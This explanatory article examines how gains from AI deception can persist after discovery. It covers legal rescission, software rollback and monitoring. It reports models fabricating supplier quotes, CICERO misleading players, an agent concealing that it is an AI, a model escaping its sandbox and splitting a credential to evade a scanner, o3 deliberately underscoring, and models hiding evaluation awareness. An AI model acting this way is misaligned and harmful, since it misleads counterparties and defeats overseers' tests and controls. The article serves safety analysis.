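# When AI deception is discovered too late to undo: legal and social gains that outlast detection

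## What a deceptive gain is, and why discovery may not remove it

An AI system deceives someone when its output leads that person to believe something false, and the false belief serves an end other than informing them. A *deceptive gain* is an advantage obtained this way, such as a signed contract, a payment, an official decision, a shift in public opinion, or wider permissions for the system. The gain may go to the AI system, to its *operator* (the person or organisation that deploys the system and on whose behalf it acts) or to a third party. Discovering the deception ends the false belief, but whether it also ends the gain depends on what has happened in the meantime and whether anyone can still reverse it.

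The question has become practical because AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision, increasingly act directly in the world. "Action" tools, which let an agent change a file, run a program or move money, rose from 27% of the tools agents used in November 2024 to 65% by February 2026, according to *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026).

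In an invented example, a company uses an AI purchasing agent to negotiate with suppliers. The agent falsely tells one supplier that a rival has made a lower offer. In response, the supplier signs a three-year supply contract at $80,000 below its price. It then turns away another buyer because the contract takes up its capacity. The company raises the agent's spending limit and publicises the saving. On day 40, someone discovers the lie.

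An AI model told a very similar lie in a simulation. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, had several models compete as vending machine operators over a simulated year. Their only goal was to make more money than the others. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made up competitor quotes when negotiating with suppliers. No real supplier lost money, and the models had a hard profit target and a management channel that never intervened, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary purchasing.

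### Defining deception without assuming intent

In everyday speech, deceiving someone implies intent. Researchers dispute whether an AI system can intend anything, so many define deception by its effects. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define it as systematically producing false beliefs as a means to some outcome other than the truth, and add that the system need not literally have beliefs or goals. One of their cases is CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*. Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised to protect England there, and then told Germany that England was convinced and the attack could begin. The promise worked as a move in the game whether or not CICERO intended to deceive England.

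Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also titled *AI Deception*, break deception into conditions. The system sends a signal. The receiver forms a belief that differs from the system's own and acts reasonably given that belief. The action brings the system an actual or potential benefit. The purchasing agent's message meets these conditions because cutting the price was sensible if a rival was cheaper, and the cut advanced the agent's task. A deceptive gain is slightly broader, since the benefit may also go to the operator or an outsider.

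An AI can deceive people without making a false statement. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) defines deception to include strategic omission and output that is technically true but misleading. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* describes a San Francisco shop that Andon Labs handed over to an AI agent named Luna. Luna did not tell job applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. Its silence would have misled any applicant who assumed the manager was human.

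Some proposals do require intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) would define deception as an intentional act that aims to distort a user's understanding or behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. A narrow definition suits a legal prohibition, because a finding of deception brings penalties, but it is less suited to studying gains because it can exclude cases like the purchasing agent's. The supplier is not the agent's user, and $80,000 may not count as significant harm, but the contract still binds the supplier.

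The target of the deception also affects what happens after discovery. In the example, a single false sentence reaches three possible targets. The first is the supplier, who is the *counterparty*, the person or organisation on the other side of a deal or exchange with the AI system. The second is the operator, the company that raises the spending limit because it believes the agent bargained well. The third is the public, which reads about a saving whose origin nobody has disclosed. The company passes the false sentence on in good faith. Duan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, single out the deception of developers, the companies that build the models, because it damages their ability to notice every other problem. The same reasoning applies to operators, who hold the logs that would show the supplier's loss.

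### Plain error and unauthorised action

Many incidents that the press and incident databases describe as AI misconduct involve no deception, and some are errors. Chen, Fang and colleagues separate deception from hallucination, in which a model produces false content but gains nothing from how a reader acts on it. If the purchasing agent had misread an old email as a current quote, the supplier would have lost the same $80,000 to a mistake. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* proposes telling the two apart by behaviour, since a deceptive system does not act as though the false proposition were true. An agent that had invented the rival offer would not record it, compare its terms, or turn to the rival if the supplier refused, as an agent that believed in the offer would.

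Other incidents are unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the software that blocks outside access, and then posted the results on the public code site GitHub. In another case, it split an access credential in two so that a security scanner would not recognise it, and told the user this in its comments. The model evaded a control in both cases, but it did not gain anything by making a person believe something false.

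Incident records often mix deception with errors and unauthorised actions. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) has a machine-written summary of the San Francisco shop, which does not represent the organisation's official view. The summary lists lies about store actions alongside surveillance of employees and an attempt, which it attributes to system errors, to hire someone in Afghanistan. Only the lies might count as deception. Errors and unauthorised actions are still relevant to deceptive gains because they can show how fast an effect spreads or how slowly people notice it.

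### Why monitoring is replacing some of the work of testing

Developers rely heavily on tests before release to judge how a system will behave. *Evaluation awareness*, the ability to tell a test from real use, makes those tests less reliable. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 transcripts of real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family scored highest.

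Models seldom disclose that they have recognised an evaluation. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%.

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, use a simple game to show why an agent's ability to recognise a test could matter so much. A principal must decide whether to deploy an agent that may be aligned or misaligned. Once deployed, the agent chooses a good action, which gives the principal a payoff of G, or a bad one, which gives the principal −1. A misaligned agent receives R from the bad action and −1 from the good one. If the agent is not deployed, everyone receives 0. If the agent knows when it is being tested,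 both types choose whatever makes deployment most likely, so the principal learns nothing about which type it has, and the misaligned type switches to the bad action after deployment.

The result changes if the principal can hide which episodes are tests. A misaligned agent that always plays the good action passes the tests but earns −1 on the real task. If it sometimes plays the bad action, it risks exposing itself in a test. With enough tests, the principal can screen out misaligned agents almost perfectly, even when they get noisy hints about whether they are being tested.

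The game assumes an agent that acts on what it knows, but real models do so inconsistently. O'Brien describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 read a hidden note stating that high-scoring models would face deletion, worked out the correct answers and submitted a failing score. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews more mixed evidence. In one experiment, changing a model's awareness of the test shifted its behaviour by amounts and in directions that differed between models. In another, inserting or deleting explicit statements of awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. A good test result is therefore still useful evidence, but weaker than it looks.

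More realistic tests recover part of the lost value. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that three measures of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 were within 2.6 times their real-traffic level in simulated deployments, and substantially higher in traditional evaluations. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the Beam model mentioned being in a test about as often in safety evaluations as in ordinary use, except in one evaluation of attempts to bypass its safeguards. But the report also acknowledges that a model's failure to mention a test does not prove it is unaware of one. Some scenarios may be impossible to make realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that nobody yet deploys such models for many high-stakes tasks, so the task alone gives a model grounds for suspicion.

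The common proposal for filling the gap is to monitor AI systems in real use. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) list models' ability to recognize tests as one reason to do so. O'Brien recommends stronger safeguards after release for the same reason, and OpenAI combines its tests with limited, monitored use and the ability to roll back. All of them keep testing, so monitoring replaces only part of the testing.

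Some monitors can stop an act before it takes effect. OpenAI's new system, for example, can pause a session and alert the user. A lie about a rival offer is harder to stop because the message reads the same whether or not the offer exists. A monitor would have to compare the message with the agent's records before the supplier saw it. If nobody makes that comparison in time, the lie can only be caught by *after-the-fact detection*, which means finding deception by reviewing logs, outcomes or complaints once the act is done. The first deceptive acts then succeed, and protection depends on undoing them. A participant in the NIST workshops raised this difficulty, asking whether there is some way to backtrack if harm arises.

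Monitoring may have the same weakness as testing. In a post on its alignment research site, OpenAI warns that if a model behaves well mainly because it believes someone is watching, it will behave well only where it holds that belief. For example, a model that handles data under strict retention limits might infer that nobody is logging its actions.

### From act to reversal

The *detection delay* is the time between a deceptive act and its discovery. In the purchasing agent's case, it is 40 days. If no one ever discovers the deception, the company keeps the whole discount.

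The next step is attribution. Someone must establish that the false statement came from this agent, acting for this company, and that it was a lie rather than the result of a misread email. This requires records, and participants in the NIST workshops complained that logs were scattered across distributed systems and that agents' unexpected behaviour was hard to track. Without attribution, the supplier may learn that no rival offer existed but still be unable to show who invented it.

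The *response delay* is the time from discovery to the first step that stops or reverses the gain, and incentives can lengthen it. The purchasing company holds the agent's logs and is best placed to find the lie, but it also profits from the lie. Rao and colleagues record a general lack of incentives to report incidents, and this company has a reason to stay silent because the incident saved it $80,000.

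Finally, reversal has to come within the *reversal window*, the period when someone can still undo all or most of the gain. *Restoration* returns things to the state they were in before the act. *Compensation* makes up for an effect with money or a counter-action but leaves the changed state in place. For contracts, the legal remedy of *rescission* cancels the agreement and returns what each side gave. The window may close through *finality*, a rule that nobody can reopen a payment, judgment or decision after a certain point. It may also close through *third-party reliance*, when outsiders who don't know of the deception trust its result and act on it. The buyer whom the supplier turned away may have signed elsewhere weeks before day 40, and cancelling the supply contract will not recover that buyer.

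The *residual gain* is whatever remains after every available remedy. In the example, it could take several forms, some of which benefit the company only indirectly or leave someone else with a lasting loss.

| What the lie produced | Who relied on it | What could remain after day 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A three-year contract at $80,000 below the supplier's price | The supplier | Deliveries at the lower price; the supplier's loss of the other buyer |
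| A higher spending limit | The company | Purchases that the agent made under that limit |
| A publicised saving | The public | A better reputation among readers who never see a correction |

Success at one step does not make up for failure at another. If discovery, attribution, response and reversal each succeeded independently in nine cases out of ten, all four would succeed in only about two out of three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). These figures are illustrative.

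### Is later detection enough?

One view is that a deceptive gain can usually be undone, because most commercial harm is financial and a court can order a company to pay. An operator that expects to repay any discount its agent wins by deception, plus a penalty, has reason to keep the agent honest even if no one inspects each message. Duan and colleagues come close to this view when they consider people who use AI to deceive others, who they think are unlikely to cause severe harm given existing legal institutions. They do not extend that confidence to AI systems that deceive strategically in pursuit of their own goals.

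Checking everything in advance also adds cost and slows honest transactions along with dishonest ones. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's live checks on model output once added more than 20% to the cost of running a model. Anthropic has since cut that overhead to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and an expensive one only on what the first check flags. This saving weakens the cost objection to automated checks, but less so to checks that need someone who knows the business to judge whether a claim is true. OpenAI's experience also favours correction after the fact. The company noticed its long-running model misbehaving, paused access, rebuilt the safeguards and restored limited use, with no serious circumvention in the following weeks. However, it was dealing with its own staff and systems, and could suspend the model without anyone else's consent.

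On the opposing view, money can be returned, but some gains become fixed within minutes and others can never be fully reversed, however fast the response. OpenAI's unauthorised post on GitHub, which was not deception, shows how quickly a gain can become fixed. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants in the same public contest had already seen the method. Six successive record submissions cite it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating at the time. Srikumar and Nguyen note that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. This was not deception for gain either, but even in that short time, anyone who copied the data could have kept it.

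People who hold this view want checks before the act, or a *holding period*, during which a gain stays provisional while someone checks it. The purchasing company could have waited before raising the spending limit or announcing the saving. But waiting would also keep honest agents under lower limits for longer.

Much of this disagreement is about facts: how long discovery takes compared with the reversal window, how large the residual gain is, and what an earlier check would have cost. The answers may differ even within one case. A payment of $80,000 could compensate the supplier for its discount, but it would not help people who still believe the company's announcement.

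## What has to be true for an action to be undone

Software engineers have studied reversal for decades, because a program that fails halfway through a task can leave its data in a contradictory state. Most of their work concerns crashes and honest mistakes rather than deception, but it separates the parts of an undo that depend on good records from the parts that depend on other people.

### Snapshots, logs and final transactions

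The simplest method is a snapshot, a full copy of the data at one moment. Restoring the snapshot undoes a change but also erases every other change made since the copy, so databases use a more selective method. They group related changes into a *transaction*, such as taking $50 from one account and adding it to another, and either all the changes take effect or none do. The database logs each item's old value and restores it if the transaction fails halfway.

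A transaction is harder to undo once another transaction has read the values it changed. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) explains that cancelling the first then means cancelling the second, which may mean cancelling a third, and so on. Standard databases avoid this chain by hiding a transaction's changes from other transactions until it *commits*, after which they treat it as permanent.

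That rule works for crashes, which interrupt a transaction before it commits. It doesn't help with a transaction that someone later finds to have "committed erroneously". Korth and colleagues use this term when the system detected no problem at the time and the reason for the error lay outside the system. A purchase based on an invented rival offer is one example. The price, signature and delivery date are all valid entries, so the database would accept them.

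### Sagas and compensating actions

Hiding changes also becomes impractical when a task takes hours or days, because everyone else has to wait. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long task into a sequence of short transactions, which other transactions can run between. If the sequence can't finish, the system runs *compensating transactions* to correct for the steps already completed. Later systems apply this saga pattern to AI agents. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes one, SagaLLM, that prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails.

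In an invented example, a company's AI agent reserves a hotel conference room for a training day, pays a $600 deposit and then emails the 20 attendees. The next day, someone discovers that the agent got a discount by falsely telling the hotel that the company was a charity. The company cancels in reverse order, emailing the attendees first so that nobody travels to a room that someone else may soon have booked. The hotel then refunds the deposit and releases the room.

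The company gets its $600 refund, but the original email is still in 20 inboxes. The second email corrects it but doesn't erase what people have read, and a guest who has already bought a non-refundable train ticket has lost the fare. The room is free again, but a choir that asked for it the previous afternoon has gone elsewhere.

The refund comes close to restoration, while the second email is only compensation. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software developers, warns that compensation may not return data to its starting state and may itself fail. It therefore advises writing each compensating step so that it can safely run more than once. Otherwise, a refund that stalled and restarted could pay out twice, for a total of $1,200.

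Compensation also requires decisions that can't be made from a log alone. Korth and colleagues give the example of a customer returning goods to a shop. Because of the sale, the shop may already have ordered replacement stock and added the customer to a mailing list. It has to decide whether to give a refund or store credit, whether to cancel the stock order, and whether to keep the customer's address. Their analysis leaves out actions such as dispensing cash or firing a missile, which can't be reversed by a later database entry.

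A more capable agent would not remove these limits. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) argues that an agent's ability to change course depends on which of its past actions are reversible, and that even an excellent planner cannot unsend an email. The paper is about users who change their minds while an agent is working, but the argument applies equally to a lie discovered late. The formal result follows almost directly from the paper's definitions of reversible and irreversible actions, so it doesn't measure how often agents run into the problem. It does suggest practical remedies. Developers can change the tools by adding a cancellation function where none exists, or arrange a task so that the irreversible steps come last.

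Kang and colleagues turn the same idea into a score between 0 and 1. An action with an exact inverse can score up to 1, an action that someone can only partly compensate for scores less, and an irreversible effect on the outside world scores 0. A sequence of actions gets the score of its weakest step:

φ(sequence) = min φ(step)

In the hotel example, releasing the room and refunding the deposit might each score close to 1. If the email scores 0, so does the whole booking. The score shows which step blocks a full reversal, but it does not measure harm, since an email to one guest and an email to a million customers would both score 0.

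Experts assign these scores by hand, and Kang and colleagues caution that finding an undo path in advance does not prove that recovery will work. They also tested a rule that blocks any action without a good enough undo path. In simulated airline customer service, the rule raised the average task score of four of six AI models by 0.11 to 0.18 points. Across airline, retail and telecom tasks, however, it improved scores in only eight of 18 combinations of model and task type. Refusing all irreversible steps can therefore stop an agent from doing useful work.

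### What exact restoration requires

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. Whoever undoes the action must already be authorized to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

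The purchasing agent's gains from the earlier example meet these requirements to different degrees. The company knows the agent's old spending limit, can reset it without asking anyone, and may never have told an outsider about the increase. The supply contract fails the second requirement, because the supplier knows its original price but can't restore it without the company's agreement. The announcement about the saving fails the third, because the public has already read it. A complete log would help with only the first requirement, because it would record what changed but wouldn't give the supplier the power to change it back.

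Waghmare and Sufi use these requirements to sort agents' actions into five classes. If an action has several effects, the one that is hardest to reverse determines its class.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Reading a database | The agent acts freely |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state that no outsider has seen | Saving a change in Git, a program that tracks versions of files | The agent acts, then notifies someone |
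| R2, compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Creating a database table | The agent asks, or stays within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | The agent asks every time |
| R4, irreversible | No action can recall the effect or make up for it | Delivering a message to an outsider | The agent never acts without explicit permission |

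Researchers disagree about how to classify some actions. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. For deception, the stricter label is safer. A correction may reach the hotel's guests in time, but the sender cannot count on that, and it doesn't help a guest who has already bought a ticket.

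To see how common each class is, Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. They placed 333 in R0. Of the other 203, they placed 115 (56.7%) in R4 and only 31 in R1. This suggests most tools that can change anything can do something irreversible. It doesn't mean most actions agents take are irreversible, because they counted each tool once, however often agents use it, and generally labeled it by its broadest effect.

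The labels are also drafts, which the researchers prepared with AI assistance. The only reviewer was Sufi, a coauthor of the paper, who rated a sample of 148 tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Sufi's ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were higher (meaning harder to undo) for 67 and were lower for six. Sufi kept 30 of the 34 sampled R4 tools in that class but agreed with only one of the 31 R1 labels. The paper does not present this as independent agreement, so the 56.7% figure is a rough guide. If the review reflects errors in the registry, it suggests that the researchers were too optimistic about which actions they could restore.

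Some of the disagreement comes from the definitions. For instance, when the registry assigns an action a class, it ignores incidental messages, such as an automatic notification to someone outside. Circumstances matter too. In tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. The browsers' settings and test methods differed, so the browser itself may not explain the result, but a single label for "close tab" would hide the different outcomes.

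The classes are more useful for deciding when an agent should ask permission than for predicting exactly what someone could recover. But requests interrupt work, and the researchers' approval rule would have produced 1,904 of them across 1,209 harmless recorded runs.

### When someone else has acted in the meantime

Even a perfect record of the earlier state can make an undo harmful. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by having a program edit a text file as an agent would, then adding a legitimate edit from a second writer before trying to remove the agent's change. They compared three methods:

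- **Full snapshot:** copy the whole original file back.
- **Guarded restore:** copy it back only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit.
- **Three-way merge:** compare the original, the agent's version and the current version, and remove only the agent's change.

The snapshot, the guarded restore and the merge all worked when nobody had made a later edit. When a second writer had changed a different paragraph, the snapshot erased that writer's work in all four test files. The guarded restore left the file alone, which protected the later edit but also kept the agent's mistake. The merge removed the mistake and kept the later edit. When both edits affected the same line, the snapshot again erased the second writer's work, and the other two methods left the file for a person to sort out.

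In a database test, the loss was less visible. An agent created a table, and another writer then added a row to it. Deleting the table also deleted that row, but it returned the database to exactly its original state, so a check against that state would have passed. In Git, the usual command for undoing the latest change removed a colleague's later contribution from the current version history and left the agent's change in place, although the colleague's file survived on disk.

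These were small tests on artificial files and databases, which the researchers chose to expose particular weaknesses, and the edits happened one at a time. The tests therefore don't measure how often such losses occur in practice. They do show that a successful undo has to remove the unwanted effect and preserve legitimate work that came later, and that restoring a snapshot can do the first without the second.

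Korth and colleagues had already defined a stricter standard. Suppose that a mistaken transaction takes place, other transactions rely on it, and someone then compensates for the mistake. The compensation is *sound* if the final state is the same as if only the other transactions had ever taken place. If S is the starting state, X is everything that happened and Y is what would have happened without the mistake or its compensation, then soundness means

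X(S) = Y(S)

Soundness is easy to achieve when the order of the changes doesn't matter. If a mistaken transaction adds 2 to a total and a later one adds 5, subtracting 2 leaves only the later addition. Soundness is harder to achieve when the mistake changes what a later transaction does.

Their flight example shows why. A plane has 100 seats, 95 of them reserved, and the airline has rejected 10 requests so far. A mistaken booking takes the last five seats. The airline then rejects another customer's request for three seats, bringing the number of rejections to 11. When the airline cancels the mistaken booking, the number of reserved seats returns to 95.

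| | Seats reserved | Requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 95 | 10 |
| After the mistake and its cancellation | 95 | 11 |
| If the mistake had never happened | 98 | 10 |

The seat count is back to its starting value, but the three-seat customer still has no booking. Korth and colleagues consider this outcome intuitively acceptable even though it isn't sound. That is reasonable for an airline's records, but less so for the customer, who may have missed the trip. The choir that the hotel turned away and the supplier's other buyer are in the same position.

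Undoing an action can also harm third parties who relied on it. Suppose by day 40 the purchasing company has resold some of the supplier's parts to a repair shop, which has installed them in its customers' machines. Taking the parts back would help the supplier but harm a shop that did nothing wrong, while leaving them in place would let part of the lie's effect stand.

This resembles the two edits to the same line, where no automatic method could satisfy both writers. But a file system can at least detect a later edit. No shared record lists everyone who has relied on a contract or an announcement, so the people who reverse it may not know whom they are affecting.

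### Rolling back an agent's memory, its tasks and their outside effects

Reversal becomes more complicated when an agent carries information from one task to the next. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, survey research on agents whose behaviour depends on stored information such as users' preferences, permissions, login credentials and unfinished commitments. They distinguish three operations that all go by the name of rollback:

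- **Internal-state rollback** reverses a change to what the agent has stored, such as a false fact.
- **Workflow rollback** compensates for a task that the agent has only partly completed.
- **External-effect rollback** undoes something that has already happened outside the agent, such as a payment.

Suppose the purchasing agent stored its invented rival offer as a real market price. The company could correct the stored price and cancel a half-finished order based on it, but this would not change the contract the supplier has already signed. An operator that has fixed the agent may wrongly believe it has also reversed the agent's gain.

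Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues examined, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 offered any form of rollback. Those 27 cover all three operations, and Ding and colleagues warn that almost certainly fewer can undo external effects. They also found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information had gone wrong, or what resources it required. These figures come from a selection of research literature, not from commercial products, which may have recovery tools that nobody has written about. Still, they suggest that researchers have paid the least attention to undoing external effects, the kind of rollback that matters most for deceptive gains.

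Even an agent's internal state can be hard to clean. Zhai and colleagues treat an agent's working context as always reversible, because software can cut it back to an earlier point. That holds within a single task, but an agent that keeps memories for weeks may have copied the false price into summaries, search indexes and routines that it reuses, and other agents may have copied it too. Deleting the original entry leaves those copies in place.

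For this reason, Ding and colleagues treat the ability to trace decisions as a precondition for rollback. Each action should link to the stored records that justified it, so that if a record later proves false, the operator can find the decisions that need repair. If the purchasing agent has made 60 purchases by day 40 and four relied on the false price, the links would identify those four. Without the links, the company would have to investigate all 60 or risk leaving some of the gain in place.

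The agent has to create these links when it acts, before anyone suspects a problem, and ordinary maintenance can later destroy them. Many agents save space by condensing old records into short summaries, which often omit where each fact came from. Permanent logs would preserve the links, but they conflict with requests to delete personal data.

Deception makes tracing harder still. An agent that invented an offer may never have stored it as a fact, so an investigator would have to start from the message to the supplier and work forward. The links would also cover only the operator's side, so they could lead to the four purchases but not to the buyer the supplier turned away.

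Finally, a rollback can cause new harm. An agent restored to an earlier saved state may repeat a step it has already completed in the outside world. It often words the repeated request slightly differently, so the receiving system treats it as new. Ding and colleagues warn that the agent could then make the same payment twice or use a permission it had already used up. To prevent this, the system needs a separate record of irreversible actions that survives the rollback, so the restored agent can look up the result of a payment instead of paying again.

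## Contracts obtained by deception

Most contracts obtained by fraud are *voidable*, which means they are valid until the deceived party cancels them. A *void* contract, by contrast, has no legal effect from the start, so neither side can enforce it. Wharton's nineteenth-century American treatise, *A Commentary On The Law Of Contracts*, describes the deceived party as having an option to confirm the contract or repudiate it. The deceiver therefore keeps the gain by default, at least until someone discovers the lie and acts.

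### Why most fraud leaves the contract standing

A deceived party has usually still agreed to something. The supplier in the purchasing-agent example knew the contract's price and its three-year term. The lie about a rival offer gave it a bad reason to sign but didn't hide what it was signing. Commercial Division Blog's *Contract Based on Misrepresentation Voidable, Not Void* (2017) reports that a New York judge took the same view that year of a lease that rested on a false but innocent statement about zoning, holding that the lease was voidable, not void.

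Fraud can make a contract void when it conceals the agreement itself. LibreTexts' *Misrepresentation* quotes the rule from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's summary of American contract law. A signature doesn't count as agreement if a false statement about the contract's character or essential terms led the person to sign, and the signer neither knew them nor had a reasonable chance to learn them. If the purchasing agent had disguised the three-year contract as a delivery receipt, the supplier might have been able to argue that no contract existed.

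Whether a contract is void or voidable also affects third parties. Goods handed over under a void contract still belong to the seller, but a voidable contract transfers ownership, so the deceiver can sell the goods on until the victim cancels.

One party's mistake can also make a contract void, but under the common-law rule reviewed by the Singapore Court of Appeal in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the mistake must concern a term of the contract and the other party must know of it. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought new oats from a farmer and then refused them because he had wanted old ones. The judges said that a seller who merely lets a buyer deceive himself can still hold him to the purchase. In a 2008 English case, a company settled a dispute over shipping charges on the basis of a wrong date. The other side noticed the error and kept quiet, but the settlement still stood.

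The supplier's false belief also concerned the circumstances, since no term of the contract referred to a rival. The supplier therefore has to rely on an exception for fraud or deceit that the judges in *Smith v Hughes* recognised. The exception fits because the agent made a false statement. If the supplier had made the mistake on its own, and the agent had noticed and silently exploited it, the supplier's case would be much weaker.

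### Rescission step by step

A claim for rescission starts with a false statement of fact that led someone to agree to a contract. Predictions and ordinary sales talk usually don't count, such as a salesman's bet that a suit will get the customer a lot of dates, an example from a law lecture transcribed on Amara. The claim that a rival had offered less is a statement of fact, and it led the supplier to cut its price.

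The supplier may not have to prove that anyone lied on purpose. According to the lecture, section 164 of the Restatement (Second) allows cancellation if the agreement was induced by either a fraudulent misrepresentation or a *material* one, meaning roughly one important enough to influence a reasonable person. Courts of equity, which developed more flexible remedies than the common-law courts, also allowed cancellation for innocent false statements, according to *Rescission and Restitution*.

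The deceived party then has to choose to cancel. In English common law, this is a self-help remedy, as Tamblyn explains in *Separating Rescission and Restitution*, citing *Car and Universal Finance v Caldwell* (1965). The victim's choice cancels the contract without a court order, although the other side can still dispute the victim's right to cancel. This can keep the response delay short. California's rules were less clear when its Court of Appeal decided *Karapetian v. Carolan*. The court found that some earlier decisions treated a notice of cancellation as irrevocable, while others let the defrauded party change its mind until it got back what it had given.

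In England, a deceived party must either cancel the whole contract or keep all of it. The supplier can't keep the three-year deal and strike out only the discount. An Australian court came closer to allowing this in *Vadasz v Pioneer Concrete* (1995). A man had guaranteed a debtor's past and future debts after the creditor told him that the guarantee covered only future ones. The court cancelled the guarantee for past debts and held him to the rest, which was the bargain he thought he had made.

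Finally, each side returns what it received. The supplier would repay the price and the company would return the parts. (Recalling a payment through a bank is a separate process.) Cancellation also ends all future duties under the contract. When a party cancels a long contract early, release from those duties can be worth more than anything the parties return.

Roman law, the ancestor of continental Europe's civil-law systems, offered a similar choice but a more explicit right to money. According to Wharton, a defrauded party could keep the contract and receive special compensation, or cancel it and recover damages for the entire loss. Under common law, a victim may need a separate claim to get damages. In an example from CALI's *Fraud and Misrepresentation*, Betty buys a book after the seller knowingly describes a third edition as a first. She can cancel the purchase, or keep the book and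 perhaps sue for damages.

### How a deceived party loses the right to cancel

The first way is *affirmation*, carrying on with the contract after learning the truth. In his chapter *Rescission Ratification*, Wharton writes that a victim who knows of the fraud can ratify the contract by accepting any benefit under it or acting on it in any way. The supplier would therefore risk losing its right if it kept shipping parts after day 40. If its software fills standing orders automatically, the supplier may need to switch that software off before it has decided what to do.

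The victim can also lose the right by delaying. Woodward finds in *The Law Of Quasi Contracts* that courts usually insisted on prompt notice if the victim had received something under the contract, or if the other side would naturally go on performing. Both conditions hold for a supply contract.

In English law, a fraud victim has a reasonable time to cancel the contract, starting only when the victim learns the truth. If the false statement was innocent or negligent, that time starts when the parties make the contract. Corrin Care describes the effect of the second rule in *Leaf v International Galleries* (1950), where a buyer lost the right to cancel after five years despite discovering the truth only shortly before the case. A detection delay of 40 days is unlikely to cause trouble under either rule, but after five years the supplier might need to prove fraud to have any chance of cancelling.

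A third obstacle arises when the party that wants to cancel can't return what it received. *Clarke v Dickson* (1858) required the return of the thing itself in its original condition, but courts of equity could accept worn goods with a payment for the damage, and sometimes money in place of the goods.

Tamblyn argues that barring a buyer from cancelling once the goods are gone can reward the deceiver. A buyer might use up and pay for the first half of an order, then discover the misconduct that led to the contract. Under the bar, the buyer must also take and pay for the second half. Tamblyn would let the buyer cancel first and settle the value of the used goods separately. He presents this as a reform of the usual view, so a deceived party can't count on it.

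The fourth obstacle is the rights of a good-faith buyer. Under section 23 of Britain's Sale of Goods Act 1979, someone who buys goods in good faith from a person with a voidable title can keep them if the original owner hasn't yet cancelled. In the US, the Restatement (Third) of Restitution gives a test for good faith. As a *Book Review* in the *McGill Law Journal* quotes it, a buyer has notice of a fact if they know it or have reason to know it. The repair shop knew nothing of the lie when it bought some of the supplier's parts, so it could keep those it bought before the supplier cancelled. The supplier lost the ability to recover those parts on the day of the resale, even if nobody had yet discovered the lie.

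The New York zoning decision indicates that a party may also lose the right to cancel if the false statement becomes true before that party gives notice. In England, a court can award damages instead of rescission when the misrepresentation was negligent or innocent, according to a revision guide from Oxford University Press. A victim who proves fraud therefore has a firmer right to cancel, and the time allowed for cancelling starts to run later.

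### When software made the statement

A court must first connect the software's statement to someone it can hold responsible. The simplest approach is to treat the software as part of the company that uses it. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, did this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, but Air Canada didn't accept applications after travel. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information, but the tribunal held it responsible for everything on its website.

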